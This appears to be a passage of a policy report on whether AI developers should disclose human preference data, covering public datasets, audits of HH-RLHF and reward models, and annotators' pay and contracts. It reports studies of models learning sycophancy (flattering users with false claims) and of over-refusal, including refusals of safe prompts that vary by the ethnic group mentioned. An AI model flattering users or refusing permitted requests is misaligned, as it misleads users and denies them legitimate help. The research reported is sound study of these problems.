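| Anthropic's HH-RLHF (2022) | About 170,000 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, plus about 39,000 conversations in which people tried to provoke bad answers | MIT | Annotators' numbers and the strength of each preference, in the comparisons |
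| NVIDIA's HelpSteer series (2023 to 2025) | About 37,000 rated answers in the first version, 21,000 in the second and 40,476 compared pairs in the third | CC BY 4.0 | Pay amounts and, in the third, judgments removed by filtering |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron post-training data (2025) | More than 25 million examples in one release, mainly model-written answers on mathematics, code and science | CC BY 4.0 | Human preferences, which are not its main content |
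| Ai2's Tülu 3 preference data (2024) | About 270,000 pairs for the smallest model; an OpenAI model judged many of them | ODC-BY, with other terms for some parts | Little, but there are few human judgments to describe |
| Ai2's Olmo 3 preference data (2025) | Several hundred thousand pairs, many from strong and weak models | ODC-BY | Little, for the same reason |
| Meta's Community Alignment (2025) | Almost 200,000 comparisons by about 3,000 people in five countries, with details such as age and political views | CC BY 4.0 | Annotators' names |

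These licences let others reuse the data, in most cases commercially, if they credit the source or keep the licence notice. Parts of the Tülu data have stricter terms because other companies' models generated them.

The most complete releases of preference data contain the fewest human judgments. Ai2 could publish the data behind its models partly because other models produced so much of it, which left few annotators to protect. Meta included detailed information about annotators in Community Alignment, but it created that research dataset for release. Meta has never published the comparisons it collected for Llama 2.

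HH-RLHF comes closest to a commercial developer's own training data. Anthropic published the comparisons within months of using them to train its early assistants. But crowdworkers had written the prompts, so publishing them did not expose customers' conversations, and Anthropic had no public chatbot to protect at the time. It has not published a comparable dataset from Claude's training.

### Would a leading developer face higher costs?

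A leading commercial developer would lose more by publishing its records than any of these organisations did. NVIDIA sells chips and benefits when other companies train more models. Ai2 is a non-profit that exists partly to make AI research open. Neither depends on selling access to a chatbot that competes with ChatGPT or Claude.

Leading developers also buy more specialised work, such as reinforcement learning tasks. At the prices Barber and Denain heard, 10,000 of these tasks would cost $2 million to $20 million. Publishing the tasks would give them to rivals for free and might make them unreliable as tests, because other models could train on the answers. The developer's records may also include its customers' conversations, of which NVIDIA and Ai2 had fewer.

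In the Transparency Index, IBM earned every point for disclosing the resources used to build its model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude from such differences that companies have a real choice about how much to disclose. IBM's example is good evidence that disclosure need not ruin a business, but weaker evidence about leading developers, because IBM does not compete to build the most capable model. OpenAI was ahead of its rivals when it described InstructGPT's annotators in 2022, but that was months before ChatGPT showed how much money was at stake.

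The additional harm would come mostly from disclosing guidelines, records, tasks and reward models. It is hard to see why disclosing the number of annotators, their countries and a pay range would harm OpenAI or Anthropic much more than NVIDIA.

### Obstacles at each level of disclosure

| What the developer would disclose | Main obstacles | How serious they are |
|---|---|---|
| Use of human feedback | Defining it | Minor; a sentence on people and AI judges would do |
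| Supplier | Contracts; rivals or attackers approaching the supplier | Moderate; a delay would help |
| Annotation guidelines | Copying; liability; gaming; American free-speech law | Moderate for the main priorities, serious for the full text |
| Annotators' number, location and pay | Privacy in small groups; getting figures from suppliers | Minor if the developer uses ranges and merges small groups |
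| Aggregate statistics | Agreeing on what to count; cost | Minor, though outsiders could not check the figures |
| Records | Copying; privacy; liability; contracts | Very serious for current data, especially users' conversations |
| Reward model | Copying; gaming | Very serious for public release, moderate for supervised tests |

Some items in the table are easier to disclose than those above them. Aggregate statistics are easier to publish than full guidelines, and disclosing a supplier's name can cause more trouble than disclosing its workers' average pay. A mandate could therefore skip a difficult item and still require ones further down.

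### Samples, audits and other partial disclosures

**Full publication** lets anyone check a developer's description of the data against the records. But the developer also faces nearly every obstacle to disclosure, so full publication suits datasets made for release better than the data behind a current commercial model.

**Samples** reveal much less than the full dataset and can still be informative. If someone draws 400 records at random, the share that concerns safety will usually be within five percentage points of the true figure, even if the full dataset contains millions of records. But samples can easily miss rare problems. If one record in 1,000 has a particular fault, a sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing none ($0.999^{400} \approx 0.67$). Someone other than the developer should draw the sample, because the developer could choose flattering examples. A sample of real conversations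 would need the same privacy checks as the full data.

Aggregate statistics protect individual annotators well and are easy to publish, but developers can choose favourable definitions. A mandate would have to specify, for example, whether agreement rates include records that the developer later removed. Otherwise, two companies could report figures that aren't comparable.

**Published guidelines** show the standard behind annotators' judgments without exposing any user. Anthropic published Claude's constitution, which suggests that a leading company can accept disclosing at least some of its standards. A developer could publish its guidelines with the hidden quality checks removed, or list only what annotators should put first when two aims conflict. It should also state which stage each version covers, because priorities can change between training and testing, as they did for InstructGPT.

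**Vetted access** is better for material that would be dangerous or unfair to publish. Courts already use a form of it when they issue protective orders, which let the other side's lawyers examine sensitive material without making it public. xAI cites one such order, from a case that authors brought against OpenAI, as evidence that training data are valuable secrets, but these orders also show that outsiders can inspect data that stay secret. For preference data, researchers could query a reward model or read records on the developer's computers and publish only their findings. An independent body would need to approve applicants and settle disputes about what they may publish, so that the developer could not choose only friendly researchers or block critical results.

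**Independent audits** give the public less detail but could make the rest of a disclosure more reliable. An auditor could compare the stated pay with invoices, check whether annotators received the published guidelines, and draw the random sample. Neither the Index team nor the researchers who grade EU summaries can do this from public documents. Audits cost more than a public form, and an auditor that depends on the developer for future business may be reluctant to criticise it. A regulator could reduce both problems by appointing the auditors and auditing only some developers each year.

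## What can outsiders learn from published preference data?

Since 2023, researchers have audited several public preference datasets and open reward models. They found, for example, that visitors to a popular comparison website voted against refusals, and that over 40% of a sample of "harmless" answers in Anthropic's public data were harmful. Nobody could have learned either fact from a model card or an EU public summary. But each finding describes what people rewarded in one dataset, and two developers can train on the same records and get models that behave differently.

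### A toy audit of answer length

Suppose a developer publishes 1,000 comparisons, and an outsider counts the words in each answer and finds that the longer one won 620 times. If length had no bearing on the choices, the longer answer would have won about 500 times, and chance would rarely shift that by more than about 30. The annotators therefore chose longer answers more often than chance can explain. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 62% win rate corresponds to a score difference of about 0.49, so a reward model that learned nothing else from these records would score the longer answer about half a point higher.

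This does not show that the annotators liked length itself, since they may have chosen longer answers for being more complete. In the landlord record, answer B is longer than answer A but also warns the tenant about eviction, so annotator 0417's choice fits either explanation.

To separate the two, the outsider needs a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the annotators' choices. She could ask experts to compare the answers for accuracy and completeness without telling them which one had won. The table shows two invented results, both consistent with 620 wins.

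| Experts' verdict | Dataset X: longer answer won | Dataset Y: longer answer won |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is better | 450 of 500 (90%) | 270 of 300 (90%) |
| Equally good | 150 of 300 (50%) | 248 of 400 (62%) |
| Shorter answer is better | 20 of 200 (10%) | 102 of 300 (34%) |
| All pairs | 620 of 1,000 | 620 of 1,000 |

In dataset X, annotators preferred longer answers because those were more often better. When experts saw no difference in quality, annotators chose longer and shorter answers equally often. In dataset Y, annotators favoured longer answers even when the extra length added nothing, and they chose a longer but worse answer about a third of the time. A developer who trained on dataset Y could end up with a model that pads its answers.

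The experts may also favor long answers, which would make the control less reliable. An outsider who could query the reward model could run a cleaner test by adding a few empty sentences to one answer and checking whether its score went up.

A narrative summary could not reveal any of this, because a statement such as "We commissioned people to compare and rate our models' answers" is true of both datasets. A published guideline to prefer concise answers would not show whether annotators followed it. The developer could publish the 62% as an aggregate statistic, but only if someone had thought to ask for it. Outsiders would still need the text of the answers to control for quality.

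### Turning choices into readable rules

Counting words is easy, but an outsider may not know what else to count. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, let a language model suggest the rules. Their method reverses Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers by written principles:

1. A model sees a pair of answers and the annotator's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it.
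2. A program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.
3. The model applies each remaining principle to the recorded pairs, and the researchers count how often it points to the answer that the annotator chose.
4. They keep the principles that predict best.

A model then judges pairs using only this short list of principles, and its agreement with the original choices measures how well the list explains them. Findeis and colleagues tested this on a dataset whose labels they had reversed, so that the model could not score well by relying on its default preferences. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without the principles and 66% with them, although the researchers had extracted the principles from only 65 pairs.

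They also looked for biases in about 13,000 real preferences. The principle of choosing an "overly lengthy" answer predicted 57.1% of the choices to which it applied in Chatbot Arena, a website (now called LMArena) where visitors vote between two models' answers. It predicted 57.7% in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,396 people about values and controversial topics. This tendency is modest and weaker than in the toy audit, and either of the toy audit's explanations could account for it because the analysis did not control for quality.

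Findeis and colleagues warn that several lists of principles can explain the same data equally well, and that a principle can predict a choice without having caused it. For example, "prefer the longer answer" and "prefer a warning about serious risk" both predict what 0417 chose.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compare two answers by converting each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracting one list from the other. A small neural network learns to describe each difference with about four of 32 possible features. A language model reads examples and puts each feature into words. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant. The table shows some results from the seven datasets they studied.

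| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
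| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

LMArena's voters penalised refusals, while the crowdworkers who produced Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset penalised compliance with violent or illegal requests. Developers often mix public datasets, and a developer who combined these two would be training on contradictory judgments.

The figure for sustainability in Community Alignment, Meta's dataset, is −34, but when Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. A developer who published only the figure, without the records, would have misled people into thinking that the annotators do not care about the environment. Three-quarters of them describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could similarly give low scores to answers on sustainability even when a user asks about it.

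Annotators can express a preference only about differences between the answers they see. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and varied in tone and in willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, Meta asked a single model for four answers with diverse values, so they varied more in content. If both answers to every question had been cautious, no audit of the choices could show whether annotators valued caution. Outsiders therefore need the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones, and it helps to know how the developer generated them.

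The features are far from a full explanation, achieving on average 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing. They are also correlations, so they do not prove why anyone chose an answer, but there is some evidence that they correspond to people's reasons. In a sample of pairs from Community Alignment, 60% of annotators' written explanations for their choices matched at least one feature the method had found in the pair, compared with 33% for features chosen at random.

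### Do annotators reward flattery?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origins in the helpfulness data in HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then estimated how well these features predicted the annotators' choices.

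The features predicted 71.3% of the choices the researchers had set aside for testing, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreeing with the user was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and annotators also rewarded truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues worked with Anthropic and could also test the reward model used to train Claude 2, which outsiders could not. They wrote prompts in which users stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive, sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. This was a severe test, because the researchers had picked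 each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts. The test did not require preference records, so vetted researchers could run similar ones without them.

Many researchers concluded from this work that human feedback teaches models to flatter. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, think that is too simple, because agreeing with a user is often right. For example, a good answer should agree with a tenant who correctly says that her landlord has to repair the heating. The team used an AI grader on HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer supported it.

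In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie, and the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, whose voters clearly favoured the more agreeable answer, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. Whether human feedback favours flattery therefore depends on who gives the feedback and what the developer asks them to do. An outsider can't assume that a commercial developer's private data resemble any of the public datasets.

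The researchers work at Meta, which created Community Alignment, the dataset that did best. Community Alignment also had the smallest gap with two other AI graders, so the result is less likely to depend on the choice of grader. The main grader agreed with the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 examples, although three of the paper's authors supplied those labels.

### What the "harmless" half of Anthropic's dataset contained

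The other part of HH-RLHF concerns harmlessness. Crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, then picked the more harmful of two answers, and the remaining one became the preferred, "harmless" answer. Anthropic deliberately did not define harm, because it wanted varied data. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, drew a random 10% of these conversations and sorted about 4,200 preferred answers by hand:

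- 11.8% were acceptable, because the model refused or explained why the request was harmful.
- 44.5% were unhelpful. The model produced nonsense, repeated the question, or did not understand it.
- 43.7% were harmful, and had won only because the alternative was worse.

The audit confirms on a large scale that a preferred answer need not be a good one. Some prompts were harmless, such as a question about what someone would write in alphabet soup, but the records don't distinguish them from prompts about violent crime. The researchers classified the conversations themselves and reviewed each one only once. Other people might have classified some differently, but they would have had to disagree a great deal to change the overall result.

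Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three older models that had received little or no safety training, so that any change would come from the dataset. When trained on only the helpfulness data, GPT-2 refused about 0.1% of both safe and unsafe prompts. When trained on the full dataset, it refused 61% of unsafe prompts but also 34% of safe ones. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its answers, up from 0.1%, probably because so many of the preferred answers came from a model that had not understood the question.

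Refusal rates varied with the group a prompt mentioned. The fully trained GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 20% of those with the word "older". The researchers suspected that the model had learned to associate certain groups with harm. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness data, while "old" and "young" appeared more often in the helpfulness data.

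To test this, the researchers removed every record whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms and retrained the models. GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts fell from 34% to 23%, but those of another model, Pythia, rose from 16% to 17%. The imbalance therefore seems to explain only part of the problem. Still, this is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the data and observed the effect. They could do so only because Anthropic had published the complete records under a licence that allowed training on them.

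### Whether a choice reflects a real preference

All these audits assume that an annotator who picks an answer has a reason. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions whether this is always true. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that the same person may answer differently a few months later. Annotators also have to choose when they may have no preference, such as between two routine greetings.

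Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether annotators are consistent. A developer could show 0417 the landlord pair again a week later, or with the answers in the opposite order. If 0417 chose differently, the original choice would be weak evidence of what 0417 valued. In tests on PRISM and another dataset, PluriHarms, the researchers left out the most inconsistent annotators. This reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

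An outsider can check whether individual annotators are consistent only if the developer publishes annotator ID numbers and has asked the same person some questions more than once. HH-RLHF's comparisons have no annotator IDs, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether a few unreliable people produced many of the odd choices. Consistency is also a limited test, because one annotator may always read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Both would pass, and a reader would need their guidelines, or interviews with them, to notice that they interpreted the question differently.

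### What open reward models reveal

A reward model can be easier to examine than the preference records it was trained on, because a researcher can test it on any prompt. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten leading open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 answers for models based on Meta's Llama and 256,000 for those based on Google's Gemma.

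The reward models' rankings agreed only weakly with those from EloEverything, a website where people choose between pairs of things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.29 between the models and the website's users. Out of more than 7,000 items, the users ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked it about 6,600th on average.

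Christian and colleagues suggest this could be a side effect of training for harmlessness. If terms for a group often appear in hateful text, a reward model may learn to give the terms themselves low scores. The imbalance that Chehbouni and colleagues found in HH-RLHF fits this explanation, but it does not prove that the same thing happened in these ten models.

These findings call for caution, partly because the website's users do not represent the public, and they saw pictures and could ask for more context. Movva and colleagues question how far results from one-word answers apply to realistic prompts. Christian and colleagues found similar patterns in longer answers, but many of those answers were ungrammatical strings that no chatbot would write.

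The ten models' rankings also differed, with an average tau of 0.55. Five ranked "Unconditional love" first among the website's items, while another ranked "Sports bra" first. An outsider therefore cannot test an open reward model and assume that OpenAI's or Anthropic's would give similar scores.

### Why the data do not settle a model's behaviour

Reward models disagree partly because developers start from different models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from a Llama model and a Gemma model using the same preference data and settings. The Llama version gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma version to words about love and relationships. The gap narrowed during training on 77,000 preferences, but stopped closing about a third of the way through.

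Overcoming the difference with another dataset took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476, so someone who had read every record still could not say which values a reward model trained on it would favour without knowing the starting model. The experiments used small models and mostly one-word answers, but the same contrast appeared between Llama and Gemma models of up to 70 billion parameters.

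Sycophancy may also come largely from other stages of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured it after every stage for Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers published their intermediate versions and nearly all of their data. On three tests for each model, the version trained only to imitate example answers already scored at least 92% as high for sycophancy as the version after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

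In one test, Olmo 3 agreed with the user's stated opinions 79.6% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 81.8% after preference training and 93.5% in its final version. Most of the increase came after preference training, when Ai2 trained the model on tasks with checkable answers, so an auditor who had only the preference data would have examined the wrong stage of training.

These results do not fully rule out human feedback as a cause of flattery. The three models are small, and AI models produced much of the preference data for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, so a developer that relies more on human comparisons might see a bigger effect. The stronger models that supply example answers may also have learned to flatter from people's choices. Yang and colleagues could trace the behaviour only because they had the data, the training recipe and the intermediate versions. A mandate that covered preference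 data alone would not allow outsiders to repeat their study on a commercial model.

A model's behavior also depends on what its developer does with the records. Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on LMArena's data and found that it picked the safe answer 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they reversed the labels on 1,000 pairs in which voters had rejected a refusal, its accuracy rose to 46.2% with no loss in the other abilities they tested. A developer could truthfully name LMArena as its source whether or not it had changed the labels.

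AI feedback can add preferences that appear in no human record. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had AI judges reward a small model's answers according to rubrics. The trained model inappropriately agreed with users about three percentage points more often when the rubrics emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness than when they played these values down. Behaviour can also change after training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points.

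Outsiders usually cannot confirm that a developer used the data it published. HH-RLHF is a partial exception, because Sharma and colleagues state that Anthropic used the helpfulness data they analysed to train Claude 2's reward model. They add that the reward model relied on human judgments for helpfulness and AI judgments for harmlessness. The faults that Chehbouni and colleagues found in the published harmlessness data are therefore a problem for the many other developers who trained on it, but poor evidence about Claude 2. Without this detail from Anthropic's staff, a reader could easily have blamed Claude 2's refusals on that data.

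### Published rules and leaked guidelines

Some developers publish the rules they want their models to follow, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Anyone can read these documents, while the audits above needed programmers, computing power and often another company's AI model as a grader. A tenants' charity that wanted to know whether a chatbot is supposed to warn people about eviction would do better to start with the rules. Written rules can also cover rare situations that might never come up in a set of comparisons.

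But preference data show what annotators rewarded, which may differ from the intentions stated in a developer's rules. A developer could have a rule favouring concise answers and a dataset like Y in the toy audit, and people who read only the rule would not see the conflict. With both the rules and the data, a researcher could use the method of Findeis and colleagues to extract principles from the annotators' choices and compare them with the published ones. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can do this for their current models, because neither company publishes the preference data for them.

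Annotation guidelines turn a company's aims into instructions for a particular job, and a leak in 2025 showed how specific those instructions can be. Business Insider obtained a spreadsheet of website rules for workers at Surge AI, an annotation firm, who were helping to fine-tune Anthropic's models. *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI* (Price, 2025) reports that workers could use Bloomberg, Harvard University and the New England Journal of Medicine, but not The New York Times or Reddit. The file was in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider alerted the company, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*.

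This list would be hard to reconstruct from preference records. An auditor might notice that answers rarely drew on The New York Times, but could not tell whether anyone had forbidden it. The list also matters to publishers, because many of the approved sites restrict the use of their content. The EU's public summary would probably not reveal the list, since its section on websites covers pages that a provider's crawlers collected, not pages that a contractor's workers consulted. Even the spreadsheet does not explain why Surge excluded a site, which could have been because of its quality, its copyright terms or the risk of a lawsuit.

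Anthropic said it had not known about the spreadsheet and that a vendor had created it "without our involvement", according to beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI*. If so, Anthropic could have published every instruction it had written and still left out rules that shaped its data. The Transparency Index would also miss such rules, because its indicator on instructions does not cover what a contractor tells its own workers.

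The same month, the magazine Inc. found another Surge document, a set of safety guidelines on subjects such as medical advice, hate speech and violence. Futurism reports that the document was last updated in July 2024. Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old and only for internal research. Outsiders could read the rules but could not tell which annotators, if any, had followed them, or for which model.

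## Does disclosure change how developers and their contractors behave?

Laws that make companies disclose how they treat people have changed what companies report more reliably than how they behave. There is some evidence that behavior improved, mostly where campaigners, shareholders or customers were ready to use the information. Annotators have few such allies, and some don't know which developer they are working for.

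A disclosure mandate relies on a chain of events. A developer publishes a fact, such as what annotators on a project earn. Someone who can act on that fact reads and understands it, then acts, perhaps by buying a different model or opening an investigation. The developer or its contractor responds by paying the annotators more.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of developers publish the fact, a capable reader notices it in 20% of those cases, the reader then acts half the time, and the developer responds half the time. The chance that disclosure changes the developer's behavior is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 4.5%. If every developer published, the chance would rise only to 5%, but if capable readers noticed the fact twice as often, it would rise to 9%. A company might also raise pay before it had to publish a figure, without any reader noticing or acting. Still, lawmakers who only get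 more developers to publish may achieve very little.

### What annotators earn

AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 in-depth interviews. AWU-CWA is a union for workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity is an advocacy group. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

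The hourly figure leaves out a lot of unpaid time. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when there were no tasks. Someone who worked the median hours and waited another eight without pay would earn $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour. A developer that published "$15 an hour" would therefore mislead readers about the job, even though the figure is accurate for paid time.

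Poor conditions can also affect the data. In the same survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they were not adequately trained for, and more than half of those given a time estimate for each task said it was often too short to do the work accurately. A union that campaigns on these issues helped run the survey, so dissatisfied workers may have been more likely to answer.

*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) identifies 17 large data-work firms operating in 43 of Africa's 55 countries. It also reports a survey of 81 workers, who described short contracts, wages below national averages and routine overwork. Most were content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules, and only 21 had labelled data. The survey is therefore weaker evidence about annotators, although some of the firms do both kinds of work.

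Many data workers outside the richest countries have no employer. Most take small tasks from global platforms such as Appen and Clickworker as independent "work providers", according to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026).

Specialists can earn much more without gaining much security. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature, follows a writer given the pseudonym Katya because she feared retaliation. She saw an advertisement for work at the data company Mercor paying $45 an hour or more, but found it suspicious and closed the page. Weeks later, still unemployed, she received an invitation to apply and took a job there. She wrote questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for judging other answers. Mercor required her to install monitoring software, and her managers called the developer only "the client". Within days of her starting, they paused the project and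 then cancelled it.

If the client had published a perfect account of its annotators' pay, Katya would not have known that it was about her.

### Contractors and the developers behind them

In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva searched public sources for the contractors that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA use. Silva works for SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies. She found at least 30 contractors, of which Amazon apparently used 18, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. The list is probably incomplete. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta had refused to disclose which annotation services they used.

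Naming the companies involved matters because developers influence working conditions that their contractors formally control. When data workers have gone to court, Google and Meta have denied being their employer and said the contractors were. A worker who could show that the developer set the price, deadlines and instructions would have a stronger argument against that denial.

Appen's work for Google shows that pressure can raise workers' pay without making their work secure. In 2023, US workers training the model now called Gemini won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour after complaints and organising. The following year, Google ended the contract, which provided about 30% of Appen's revenue, and said it would move the work to new suppliers for efficiency. This doesn't prove that Google left because of the rise, but a developer with many contractors can respond to bad publicity about one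 by switching to another. A disclosure that listed only current suppliers would not show the switch.

Fairwork, a research project that scores companies out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, provides the closest thing to a test of disclosure among these contractors. Sama, which has labelled data in Kenya, at first met none of Fairwork's thresholds. After discussions with Fairwork, it supplied more evidence and made 24 policy changes, and by 2023 it scored 5. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sama dropped to 3 in the next evaluation. Outside scrutiny seems to have changed Sama's policies, but some of the higher score came from better evidence about existing practices, and the improvement did not fully last.

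### Who could use the information

Different readers need different facts, and the chain breaks at a different point for each of them.

| Reader | Facts that would help | Where the chain may break |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators and unions | The names of the developer and contractor; pay, including unpaid time; contract terms | Workers fear losing the job, and the developer can change contractor. |
| Rightsholders | The sites and works that annotators consulted | Developers may not publish them. |
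| Business customers | Annotators' languages and expertise; what guidelines put first | Customers may have few comparable models to choose from. |
| Researchers | How the developer filtered the records and measured agreement; access to a sample | Developers can ignore the findings. |
| Regulators | Contracts, invoices and full guidelines | The regulator may lack staff, or have no power over pay. |

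Developers can disclose contract terms with little effort, and this information could directly help annotators choose between platforms. According to Silva, journalists reported in 2024 that a crowdwork platform used by Google made workers give up their right to collective legal action. Wang and colleagues state that Translated, one of the suppliers for NVIDIA's dataset, has no clause in its contracts waiving legal recourse, and that its annotators can appeal against bad ratings.

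Business customers may have the best chance of getting a response, since developers want their money and purchasing departments already ask suppliers questions. Those questions don't currently seem to cover working conditions. Amazon, for example, screens the annotation firms on its cloud marketplace for cybersecurity and employee confidentiality agreements, but Silva found no indication that it screens them for working conditions.

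Disclosures often lack the information rightsholders would need to challenge developers. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, for example, names no crawled websites. No EU or Californian rule clearly requires developers to publish annotators' instructions, such as the leaked list of websites for Surge AI's workers.

Researchers have read the disclosures to assess their quality. Blankvoort and colleagues graded the EU summaries, Maynard compared them, and Johnston checked Anthropic's California filing against the statute. None of these uses involved a lawsuit, a purchase or a request to exercise a legal right.

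The AI Office's power to impose fines seems to have prompted developers to publish summaries. Publishing them does not show that developers treat annotators any differently, and the office does not enforce labour law.

### Workers' own requests for information

Some workers have obtained useful documents without any public disclosure. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, people can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The organisation must normally reply within a month, or three if the case is complex. The law can also cover people outside Europe if their data flow into or out of the EU.

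Tighanimine and colleagues used this right with content moderators in Kenya and Nigeria. In four cases, they obtained documents from outsourcing companies, including employment contracts and confidentiality agreements that the companies had never given to the workers. A contract states what the employer owes the person who signed it, so it is more useful to that person than a published average. But the replies varied in content, and people have to know which company holds their data before they can request it.

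In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints about Outlier, a platform where Scale AI's contributors train models. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the complaints concern the tracking of workers and biometric identity checks. No regulator has established wrongdoing. Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. A company can therefore use disclosure to defend a practice that others want to change.

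### Would secrecy clauses defeat a mandate?

Secrecy clauses that bind annotators threaten a disclosure mandate more than clauses between developers and contractors do, because the latter commonly allow disclosures that the law requires. Annotators are best placed to notice that a published figure is wrong, and a secrecy clause may stop them from telling anyone.

People who sign a confidentiality agreement may stay silent even about matters it does not cover. The moderators whom Tighanimine and colleagues studied had to sign such agreements but did not receive copies, so they could not check what they were free to discuss.

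Scale AI's claims about pay, for example, need checking. Wang and colleagues repeat the company's account of its methods for setting fair and competitive pay, but journalists found workers in the Philippines who reported earning less than the legal minimum for labelling data for Google's self-driving car division. Scale AI told SOMO that it has safeguards to keep earnings at or above local minimum wages. Both accounts could be true of different projects or years, but readers would have only the company's account if the workers could not speak.

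A mandate would therefore work better if it stopped companies from enforcing secrecy clauses against workers who discuss their pay, hours and contract terms. It could also require contractors to tell annotators whose model they are training. If the developer has a good reason for delay, this might happen after the project ends.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

Supporters of disclosure have often pointed to restaurants in Los Angeles County, which began displaying hygiene grades in their windows in 1998. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, that customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and that the number of people going to hospital with foodborne illness fell by an estimated 20%.

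The estimate came from comparing the change in Los Angeles with the change in the rest of California. If the rate in a county with grades fell from 5 to 4 cases per 100,000 people while the rate across the rest of the state stayed at 3, the estimate would include the whole fall as an effect of the grades. But if the rate in neighbouring counties without grades had also fallen from 5 to 4, the cause would probably be something that affected the whole area.

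In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 1983–2009. They found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before Los Angeles introduced restaurant hygiene grades, and that cases there had been falling since a peak in 1994. When they applied the original study's method to other Southern Californian counties, they found nearly the same "effect", although those counties had not changed their grading.

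In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result for the comparison with the whole of the rest of the state, but acknowledged that the fall in illness was not significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customers, so the grades may well have changed how restaurants and diners behaved, but the benefit to health is much less certain. Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted grading after the original study, and someone cited the illness finding in support in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

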